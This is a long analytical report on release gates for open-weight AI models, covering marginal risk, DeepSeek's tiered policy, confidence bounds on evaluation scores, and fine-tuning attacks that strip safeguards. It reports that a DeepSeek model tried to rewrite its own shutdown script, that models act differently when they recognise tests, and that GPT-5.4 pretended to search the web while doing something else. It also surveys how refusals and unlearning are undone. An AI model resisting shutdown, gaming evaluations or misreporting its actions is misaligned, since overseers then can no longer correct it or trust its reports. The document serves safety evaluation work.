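Comparison thresholds rest on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. If H(A) is the harm to expect when attackers have a set of tools A, then the marginal risk of publishing a new model m is

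H(A and m) − H(A).

The argument for using this difference is that it's the only thing the developer's decision can change. If attackers could do almost all the same harm just as easily with another model, withholding the new one deprives researchers and ordinary users of it while preventing almost no harm.

Suppose an amateur who tries to break into a company's network succeeds 2 percent of the time without AI, 10 percent with the best existing open-weight model, and 11 percent with the new model. The new model adds nine percentage points compared with having no AI, but only one compared with what amateurs can already download. If the developer cancelled the release, amateurs would still succeed 10 percent of the time.

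xAI reasoned in the same way about single answers in 2025. It might let its models respond to an otherwise restricted request if the information was already easy to find, for instance with an internet search.

Tse and colleagues agree that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. They would also decide how much testing a model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one level with them would get standardised tests, and one well below them would get lighter checks. They add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

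The outcome depends heavily on what the developer includes in A. Attackers can't use a hosted model as freely as a downloaded one, because the provider can watch and block them. Suppose the company in the hospital example counted a hosted model that completes 55 hacking tasks at its full score. A new open-weight model that completed 50 tasks would then appear to add nothing, even though it would be at the red line and would be the first model at that level that anyone could use unobserved.

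Price matters as well. A new model might score the same as an older one at a tenth of the cost. Comparing their scores would show no added risk, but more people could afford to use the new model for attacks.

A comparison on release day also can't show how much harm a model will do later. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model published in January 2025 that works through problems step by step. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is still easy to jailbreak, and further training by others can weaken its protections. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests whenever they materially change the training data, the training methods, the tools available to the model or how they release it.

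### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek combined comparisons with red lines in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. A year earlier, it had released its V3.2 model apparently without any prior safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the document is a 12-page summary on the company's Transparency Center website. It covers four areas of risk: hacking, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation such as mass persuasion, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model of the time and with the leading closed models available through a hosted service. It then assigns the new model one of three levels based on the result.

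| Level | How the model compares in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model but weaker than the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
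| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | No publication unless a red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin and the committee approves |

The invented model that completes 30 hacking tasks would be at L1 for hacking, since the strongest open-weight model completes 32. It would be at L2 if it completed 40 and at L3 if it completed 55.

DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area, not by an overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). An overall ranking could miss a model that has mediocre average scores but is among the best in the world at, say, chemistry.

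It also approves hosting and publication separately, so a model available on DeepSeek's website may never be released for download. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that the company hasn't named any model it intends to keep closed. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights and that the question is usually which channel to use and on what conditions.

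DeepSeek tests a model in all four areas without the guardrails of its hosted service before it publishes weights at any level. A Concordia AI test that ChinaTechNews describes suggests that this could make a large difference. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them, so testing only the hosted version would have understated the rate by more than two-thirds.

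The same result raises doubts about the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they saw no substantial evidence that open release increases it. DeepSeek was probably right to include loss of control.

The company also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that a model able but not inclined to deceive people poses a different risk from one that is both able and inclined. This distinction is less reassuring for open weights, since another team can train the inclination into the model.

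The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Liu reports that they come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. Some of the people who build the model and run the product therefore help decide whether the model is safe to publish. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. This rule protects the test results, but it doesn't make the committee's decision about how to act on them independent.

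If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that Alibaba and Tencent had already released advanced models with reduced hacking ability.

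ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek's future model cards will list the risks the company evaluated and its reasons for publishing the model. But DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the full safety-margin analysis for its strongest models, so outsiders may be unable to check its conclusions.

DeepSeek derives the levels from comparisons with other models, but company statements quoted by Actualno say its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. It sets no fixed numerical limits. At L3, where the stakes are highest, the decision therefore depends on the distance between a risk estimated by experts and a red line drawn by experts, neither of which is expressed as a number. DeepSeek could fairly reply that nobody has a reliable way to turn a test score into a probability of disaster, so a precise limit might only look more rigorous, but it could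 still publish the tests it used and the size of the margin it found.

The L3 rule may not apply often. As long as open-weight models stay months behind closed ones at hacking, few of DeepSeek's models will reach L3 in that area. L2 will matter more, because any open-weight model that sets a new record reaches it by definition.

Measurement problems could put a few more models in L3. DeepSeek can test its American rivals only as hosted services, where refusals lower their scores. If DeepSeek underestimates the closed models, its own models will reach L3 sooner than they should, which errs on the side of caution.

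### How each release raises the baseline

The main objection to marginal risk is that every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a series of small, acceptable steps can add up to a very large increase in risk. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their framework.

A hypothetical attack has ten stages, all of which must succeed. A gate lets a company publish a model if the model's success rate at each stage is at most five percentage points above that of the strongest open-weight model. Five models come out one after another.

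| Model | Success rate per stage | Rise over the previous model | Gate | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 70% | | | 3% |
| Release 1 | 75% | 5 points | Pass | 6% |
| Release 2 | 80% | 5 points | Pass | 11% |
| Release 3 | 85% | 5 points | Pass | 20% |
| Release 4 | 90% | 5 points | Pass | 35% |
| Release 5 | 95% | 5 points | Pass | 60% |

The last column is the success rate per stage raised to the tenth power, which assumes that the stages are independent and the attacker gets one try. Every model passes, but the chance of a complete attack rises from 3 to 60 percent. Release 5 would have failed the gate if a company had tried to publish it while the existing model was still the strongest, because it is 25 points above that baseline.

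Someone who favors judging releases by marginal risk could fairly object that this gate measures the wrong thing, since Release 5 adds 25 points to the chance of a complete attack and any sensible limit on that increase would have blocked it. Such a limit would slow the rise in risk across releases but not stop it. If each release could add up to five points, twelve releases could still raise the chance of a complete attack from 3 to 63 percent.

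A company could allow no rise and publish only models that are no more capable than the strongest open-weight one. It would then never raise the baseline itself, but as soon as one publisher without such a rule released a stronger model, everyone else could move up to that level, so the least careful publisher would in effect set the threshold for the rest.

There are probably many candidates for that role. Actualno reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only about 31 of them (3.6 percent). Some companies may have run tests without publishing the results, but a competitor has no way to know that.

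DeepSeek's policy has this weakness at L1. If Moonshot published a much stronger model in the spring, the upper limit of L1 would rise with it. A DeepSeek model that needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval in the winter would then need neither. DeepSeek's own L2 releases would have the same effect unless it left them out of the comparison. The boundary of L3 also rises whenever a stronger closed model comes out. Only the red lines stay fixed, and DeepSeek requires an analysis of them only from L2 upwards.

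### Reviews, ceilings and better defences

Tse and colleagues respond that developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend justifies a different threshold. DeepSeek will review its policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, but that review is general and not aimed at cumulative risk.

A review needs a fixed point of comparison to catch a gradual increase across releases. A company could test each new model against both the latest open-weight model and the strongest one available on a set date. In the table, release 3 is only five points above release 2 but 15 points above the existing model.

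Periodic reviews can come too late. If the releases in the table came out every three months, a yearly review would come just after release 4, when the chance of a complete attack had reached 35 percent. The company could still withhold release 5, but it couldn't recall the first four. It would do better to set a limit in advance, such as a total rise of ten points per stage in any one year. Releases 1 and 2 would reach that limit.

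The other common reply is to add a fixed ceiling that applies no matter how capable other models are. With a ceiling of 20 percent on the chance of a complete attack, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would fail.

A ceiling has a drawback when other publishers ignore it. Suppose a rival has already released a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time at each stage, and a careful company has one that succeeds 88 percent of the time. Under the ceiling, the company must hold its model back, although attackers can already download a better one. Judged by marginal risk, withholding the model deprives the public of something useful while adding almost no safety.

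A company has two decent reasons to withhold a model that exceeds its ceiling, even if a rival has already released a similar one. The second model may be cheaper to run or easier to alter than the first, so it could add more risk than its score suggests. Publishing because a rival did also gives the next company the same excuse. But neither reason shows that withholding this particular model would prevent much harm. The main benefit of keeping to the ceiling in such a case is that the rule stays credible.

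A developer can reduce that drawback by using comparisons to decide how thoroughly to examine a model and a ceiling to decide whether to publish it. DeepSeek does roughly this from L2 upwards, with its red lines as the ceiling. Extending the red-line analysis to L1 would close most of the gap that a rising baseline creates, but would require extra work on models that usually add little risk.

Ceilings work best when most publishers share them, because a rival is then less likely to have already made one publisher's restraint pointless. Tse and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel that considers shared, standardised thresholds urgent. They also note that nobody had yet worked out thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

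Supporters of open weights can also question whether a rising baseline means rising harm. If defenders used each new model to fix enough flaws to make every stage of the attack five points harder, the chance of a complete attack in the table would stay at 3 percent. For this reason, Tse and colleagues allow for capability thresholds to rise over time, as people who use open models find threats and build defences. But they say risk will fall only if defences improve faster than attackers gain from new models.

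A developer could partly test that condition by running the same old model every year against networks with up-to-date security. If it breaks into as many networks as it did a year earlier, there is little sign that defences have improved against that kind of attack, and the developer has no grounds for raising its threshold.

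## Deciding pass or fail when scores are uncertain

The score a developer compares with its threshold is only an estimate. The developer wants to know how often a model would give harmful answers to all prompts of a certain kind, but it can test only a sample of them. Another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. Running the same prompts again can also change the score, because models' answers are usually partly random. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, notes that two scores for the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

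### Six failures in 1,000 prompts

In this invented example, a developer will publish a model's weights only if the model gives harmful answers to less than 1 percent of prompts. The developer draws 1,000 prompts independently from a large pool, and we assume for now that it grades every answer correctly. Six answers are harmful, a rate of 0.6 percent.

That looks like a clear pass, but a model with a true rate of 1.1 percent would give six or fewer harmful answers about 8 percent of the time. To allow for luck of this kind, the developer can calculate an upper bound, the highest true rate that still fits the result reasonably well. For x failures in n prompts, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the rate U that solves

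Σ C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to x.

The left side is the chance that a model with true rate U fails x times or fewer, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. For six failures, U is about 1.2 percent, so the test hasn't ruled out a rate above the limit. If the gate requires the upper bound U to be below 1 percent, five failures are also too many (1.05 percent), but four are acceptable (0.91 percent).

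With no failures at all, the equation shrinks to (1 − U)^n = 0.05. The number of clean answers needed to support a limit L is then

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − L),

which comes to 299 prompts for a 1 percent limit. A handy approximation is 3 ÷ L, so a limit of 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 prompts without a single failure.

The 95 percent figure means that a model at or above the limit will pass no more than 5 percent of the time. The probability that a model which passed is below the limit is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many models at or above the limit the developer tests.

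Many testers use a simpler formula, which adds 1.645 standard errors (√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)) to the measured rate p. It works badly when failures are rare. With five failures, it gives an upper bound of 0.87 percent, and the model passes. With none, the standard error is zero, so the upper bound is zero too, which would mean that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that intervals of this type, meant to contain the true rate 95 percent of the time, did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one and consider the exact method used above too cautious. In this example, the Wilson and exact methods lead to the same decisions, since the Wilson bound is 1.02 percent for five failures and 0.89 percent for four.

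Capability tests are often far smaller. By the exact formula, a model that completes none of ten hacking tasks could still have a success rate of up to 26 percent on similar tasks.

### Repeated attempts

A tempting alternative is to compare the measured rate directly with the limit, so that a model passes with ten failures or fewer. If a model passes one test with probability q, its chance of passing at least once in k independent tries is

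1 − (1 − q)^k.

The table compares the two rules for models with different true rates.

| True rate | Ten failures or fewer, one try | Ten or fewer, best of three | Four or fewer, one try | Four or fewer, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 99% | over 99.9% | 44% | 82% |
| 1.0% | 58% | 93% | 2.9% | 8.4% |
| 1.2% | 35% | 72% | 0.7% | 2.2% |

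Under the ten-failure rule, a model that is over the limit passes about a third of the time, so a team that can test it three times will probably get a pass. Submitting slightly different checkpoints has the same effect. If ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 1.2 percent, the chance that at least one passes is 99 percent.

The four-failure rule holds up much better. Still, three tries give a model exactly at the limit an 8.4 percent chance of passing, more than the 5 percent that the developer meant to allow. A developer that plans for three tries can divide the 5 percent among them, which in this case means accepting at most three failures each time. (Retrained models also need fresh prompts.)

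If the weights haven't changed between tries, the developer should pool the results. Across 3,000 prompts, up to 20 failures keep the upper bound on the failure rate below 1 percent. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent then passes 92 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 1.2 percent passes 0.3 percent of the time. Pooling passes the first model more often and the second less often than taking the best of three under the four-failure rule.

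### Related and unrepresentative prompts

The calculations so far assume that the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce 1,000 prompts by taking 100 requests and wording each in ten ways, and a model that refuses one wording will tend to refuse the others. The number of independent prompts that such a set is worth is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of wordings per request and r is the correlation between answers to the same request. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 prompts are worth about 182. Even a perfect score would then give an upper bound of 1.6 percent, so no result could meet the 1 percent limit.

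Asking the same question several times also makes the uncorrected standard error too small. *evalci* cites work in which correcting for repeated sampling more than tripled the standard error. A tester would get an error three times as large from a ninth as many independent prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found that such corrections are unreliable in small tests, and a developer would do better to write new requests than to reword existing ones.

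The prompts also have to resemble the ones the developer cares about. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared this set with a random sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations in which the new model wrote the next reply. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The ordinary conversations were right 84 percent of the time on all the kinds of misbehaviour tracked, and 92 percent of the time on those that the difficult prompts also covered. A developer can still base a gate on difficult prompts, but a 1 percent rate of harmful answers on such a test doesn't mean that one answer in a hundred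 will be harmful in use.

Random samples rarely include the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of including it at least once. Developers need tests that deliberately look for failures that serious.

### Grader errors

An AI grader can miss harmful answers and can also flag harmless ones. If h is the true share of harmful answers, s the share of those that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, then on average

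measured rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derive this relationship, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. When true rates are low, false alarms matter most, because nearly all the answers are harmless. Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. A model with a true rate of 0.6 percent will have a measured rate of about 1.5 percent and fail. A grader that seldom raises false alarms can instead make the measured rate too low. If it catches half of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, a model with a true rate of 1.5 percent will have a measured rate of about 0.85 percent.

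More prompts only make these wrong numbers more precise. The developer can correct them by solving the equation for h:

h = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f).

The correction needs good estimates of s and f, which come from answers that people have also labelled. With the first grader, it turns 1.47 percent back into 0.6 percent. But if the grader's false-alarm rate were 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected figure would be 1.2 percent, and testing the grader on 500 harmless answers could hardly distinguish those two rates. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty about the grader in the final interval, and recommend a small pilot to decide how many answers of each kind people should label.

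Having people read every flagged answer removes the false alarms cheaply, since there would be only about 15 in this example. Finding the missed ones takes more work. If readers check 300 of the unflagged answers and find nothing harmful, the upper bound on what the grader missed is still about 1 percent, which is the whole limit. For a test of this size, the developer may as well have people read all 1,000 answers. (People disagree about borderline answers too, so the policy needs to be clear enough for them to apply consistently.)

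### Many suites at once

Developers usually test several kinds of harm separately. Suppose a developer uses 20 suites of 1,000 prompts, applies the four-failure rule to each and requires the model to pass them all. If the results are independent, a model with a true rate of 0.3 percent on every suite has an 82 percent chance of passing any one of them but less than a 2 percent chance of passing all 20. Its true rate would have to be about 0.1 percent for it to have a 93 percent chance of passing them all.

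Requiring a pass on every suite doesn't make false passes more likely. A model that is over the limit on one suite still has less than a 5 percent chance of passing that suite. False passes do become more likely if the team can choose which suites count after seeing the results. A model with a true failure rate of 1.2 percent on all 20 suites would pass at least one about 14 percent of the time under the four-failure rule, and almost always under the ten-failure rule.

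### Weak elicitation

The bounds in this section also treat the testers' effort as fixed. A model that solves a hacking task in 5 percent of its tries will usually fail if it gets one try, but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Anyone with the weights can keep trying as long as they pay for the computing. Giving the model one try at each of 1,000 tasks would measure its single-try success rate very precisely, but not its chance of success over repeated tries.

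Under METR's draft template, testers would run a model until its performance levels off or the cost matches what a skilled person would charge for the same task. They would also check the records of each run for broken tasks and wrong scoring, and disclose sample sizes and statistical power (the chance that a test detects a problem of a given size). According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, the European Union's code of practice calls for safety margins to cover uncertainty. A margin for weak elicitation has to be added on top of the confidence bound.

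### Models that recognise a test

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted or act differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes this as the difference between capability and propensity.

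In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tested how awareness of being tested affects the behaviour of three open-weight models. They located the internal activity that accompanied remarks such as "the user might be testing me" in a model's written reasoning, then edited the weights to weaken or strengthen that activity. They gave each model 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real university, and counted how often it used the tool provided for the task.

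| Model | Unedited | Test recognition weakened | Test recognition strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Qwen3 did twice as many harmful tasks when it was less likely to suspect a test, a worrying result for anyone running a gate. The other two models did fewer. They may have treated a suspected test as an exercise with no real consequences, in which case a test would make them look more dangerous than they are. The type of test a model suspects also seems to matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety.

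Editing a model's internals can't cleanly isolate the effect of test recognition, because the same parts may also produce refusals directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in QwQ-32B in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They held 30,000 neurons associated with test recognition at their normal level and used harmful requests on which the model's reasoning never mentioned a test, with or without the change. Refusals fell from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, compared with 54.5 percent when they treated randomly chosen neurons the same way. From a further experiment, they estimated that about half of the drop came from a refusal signal carried by the same neurons, and that unspoken recognition of the test could account for at most 39 to 47 percent. Qwen3's doubling may therefore overstate the effect of test recognition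 alone. The result also suggests that searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" isn't enough to detect test recognition. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, likewise conclude that testers should treat what a model represents internally as separate from what it writes.

Changing the prompt avoids the problem of editing the model. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, put 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models. On average the models complied with 18.0 percent of the requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 percent when the prompt described the situation as real. Both statements may simply have made the models more careful, so the first drop is not clear evidence that they behave better for an examiner.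 The measured effect also depended on the grading method. Of 140 comparisons, 21 showed statistically significant changes when an AI graded the responses, and one did when a keyword search was used.

The evidence therefore supports a real effect that varies in size and direction from model to model. Its consequences for a gate could be large. If a model behaved twice as badly outside the test, an upper bound of 0.9 percent in the test would correspond to 1.8 percent in use, and testing on 100,000 prompts would not correct this gap.

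More realistic prompts are a better remedy. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, all three of their measures of test recognition stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in actual use. The method can still badly underestimate a problem. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, but the actual rate was 35.2. An open-weight publisher without a popular chat service can use public collections of conversations, which gave less accurate but still informative predictions for OpenAI's models.

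### What strict bounds cost

The four-failure rule holds back many models that are within the developer's limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, fails the rule 56 percent of the time.

Whether that is worth it depends on how many bad models come up for release and how much harm they would do. In an invented example of 100 models, 80 are good, with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, and 20 are bad, with a rate of 1.2 percent. On average, the ten-failure rule passes 79 good models and seven bad ones, while the four-failure rule passes 35 good models and almost no bad ones. The four-failure rule therefore prevents about seven more bad releases but holds back 44 more good models, so it is the better choice if a bad release does more than six or seven times as much harm as a needless delay.

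It makes sense to use strict bounds for a capability that could help someone cause mass casualties, because that harm could easily be thousands of times greater than the harm from delaying a release. It makes sense to be more relaxed about ordinary refusals, since a model that gives harmful answers 1.2 percent of the time is barely worse than one at the limit, and people who download the weights can often remove the refusals anyway.

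The choice of bound also determines who has the burden of proof. A gate could instead block a model only when the test shows, with the same 95 percent confidence, that its failure rate is above 1 percent. That rule would allow 15 failures in 1,000, and the model at 1.2 percent would pass 85 percent of the time. It rewards small tests, because using fewer prompts makes it harder to show that a model exceeds the limit, though someone who thinks most releases are harmless might defend it. Requiring the upper bound to be below the limit gives the developer a reason to test more.

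With larger tests, a strict rule also fails far fewer models that are within the limit. With 5,000 independent prompts, up to 38 failures keep the upper bound below 1 percent. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent then passes about 99 percent of the time, and one at 1.2 percent passes about 0.2 percent of the time. A model closer to the limit, at 0.8 percent, would still pass only about 42 percent of the time.

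Prompts for refusal tests are fairly cheap to write, but good tests of specialist skill are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a benchmark of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. If a developer has only ten hacking tasks and the model fails them all, the upper bound on the model's success rate is still 26 percent. Getting the bound under 10 percent would take 29 tasks without a success. A developer that can't afford that many has to set the danger level with the uncertainty in mind, or admit that the decision rests mostly on expert judgement.

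## Testing the weights as others could change them

The score describes only the version of the model that the developer tested, no matter how many prompts they used, and people who download the weights may run a very different version. A release gate can test any of three versions. The same model can look harmless in one version and dangerous in another, as in this invented example.

| Version tested | Harmful tasks completed, out of 100 | Decision it suits |
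|---|---|---|
| The hosted service, with its guardrails | 1 | Whether to open the service to customers |
| The weights as released | 8 | What to tell people who will run the model unaltered |
| The most dangerous version someone else could make | 45 | Whether to publish the weights |

The decision to publish should depend on the last row, because a developer that uploads a model also makes available every version that other people have the resources to make from it, including versions that never refuse a request.

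The last row needs a limit, because with enough money, data and skill, a team could turn almost any model into a dangerous one, and most of the danger would then come from the team's own work. A developer therefore has to state which attacker it has in mind and ask how much the weights add to what that attacker can already do. A state laboratory that could train an equally good model would save some time and money by downloading one. A group of ten people with some machine-learning skill might gain a capability it couldn't get any other way, so attackers of that kind should count most in the decision.

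The released weights still need a separate test, because many people will run them unaltered and others will weaken the safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which further training on harmless material eroded a model's refusals.

Developers have often tested the weights only as released. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Meta's published accounts of its red-teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no attempt to alter the models. DeepSeek's tests without its hosted guardrails go further than testing the hosted service, but a model can still score low on them because it refuses requests.

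### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much refusals can hide. They tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and estimated each model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that the model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises when someone removes the safeguards.

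Accuracy on biology in the Llama 3 family rose from about 55 percent for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85 percent for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5 percent for most of the original models to as much as 95 percent for altered ones. The table applies those two compliance rates to the smallest and largest models.

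| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | Capability at 5% compliance | Capability at 95% compliance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion weights | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With the safeguards in place, the largest model looks about as safe as the smallest, so a gate that tested only the released weights could easily pass both. The gap also widened with size in Qwen 2.5.

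These numbers are rough. Each question had four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25 percent right and would still score 0.24 at 95 percent compliance. The questions were also harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues concede that a model might do worse on dangerous ones. Some of the altered models were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on ordinary trivia questions, though the loss was smaller in bigger models. The rise in scores with model size is more convincing than any single score, but it comes from only two model families.

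### Safeguards that are meant to last

Testing the released weights would be almost enough if their safeguards survived alteration. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, 2025) reports that a method called TAR kept safeguards in place through hundreds of steps of further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying too heavily on current versions of such methods.

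Other tests have mostly supported the warning. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, in this case hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge, first with prompts alone and then by altering the model. The table shows results for the original model and three of the eight methods. Guessing would score 25 percent.

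| Model | Accuracy before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best alteration | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. Altering the model brought nearly all of it back in two of these three cases. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of further training were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. TAR was the most resistant, but the models treated with it could barely hold a conversation, so few people would want to use them.

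Hossain and colleagues ran a broader study, applying nine kinds of alteration to 21 open-weight models. They scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general-knowledge test. Without that condition, some altered models looked very harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make them useful to an attacker. All 21 models, including five that researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 for harmful compliance under at least one attack.

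Hossain and colleagues also note that the people who invent such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while the best defences that other teams have attacked lasted only several hundred steps. The inventors probably report their results honestly, but they test against the attacks they had in mind when they built the defence, much as a developer can train a model towards a known test suite.

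Some attacks don't involve training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried simpler, well-known strategies on models that researchers had hardened against harmful training. Success rates rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to harmful training is an incomplete measure of how robust a safeguard is.

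A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering out material on an entire field of science can produce fairly durable safeguards, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as rudeness, or for niche topics does not. They think hacking may be especially hard to filter because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

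Newer tools have greatly reduced the skill needed to remove a model's safeguards. In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 models with their refusals edited out, and by May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes expensive. A safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove will stop most amateurs, but only one person has to pay, because the altered copy can then circulate freely. A safeguard should therefore count toward passing a gate only after several outside teams have tried hard to break it and failed.

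### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI ran the most detailed published test of this kind. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company attacked the larger model with malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove refusals or raise dangerous capability. They argue that earlier developers mostly reported how often a model refused, and so studied only the version they released.

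The imagined attacker understood machine learning, had good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), could gather specialist data and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The assumption that the attacker couldn't build its own model therefore seems to rest more on a lack of expertise than a lack of money.

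OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold in a category if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, that means giving novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. The study covered biology and hacking but left out self-improvement, because the model was far below the High threshold there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

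OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without lowering its general ability. OpenAI then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests in a simulated computer environment. It kept both versions private.

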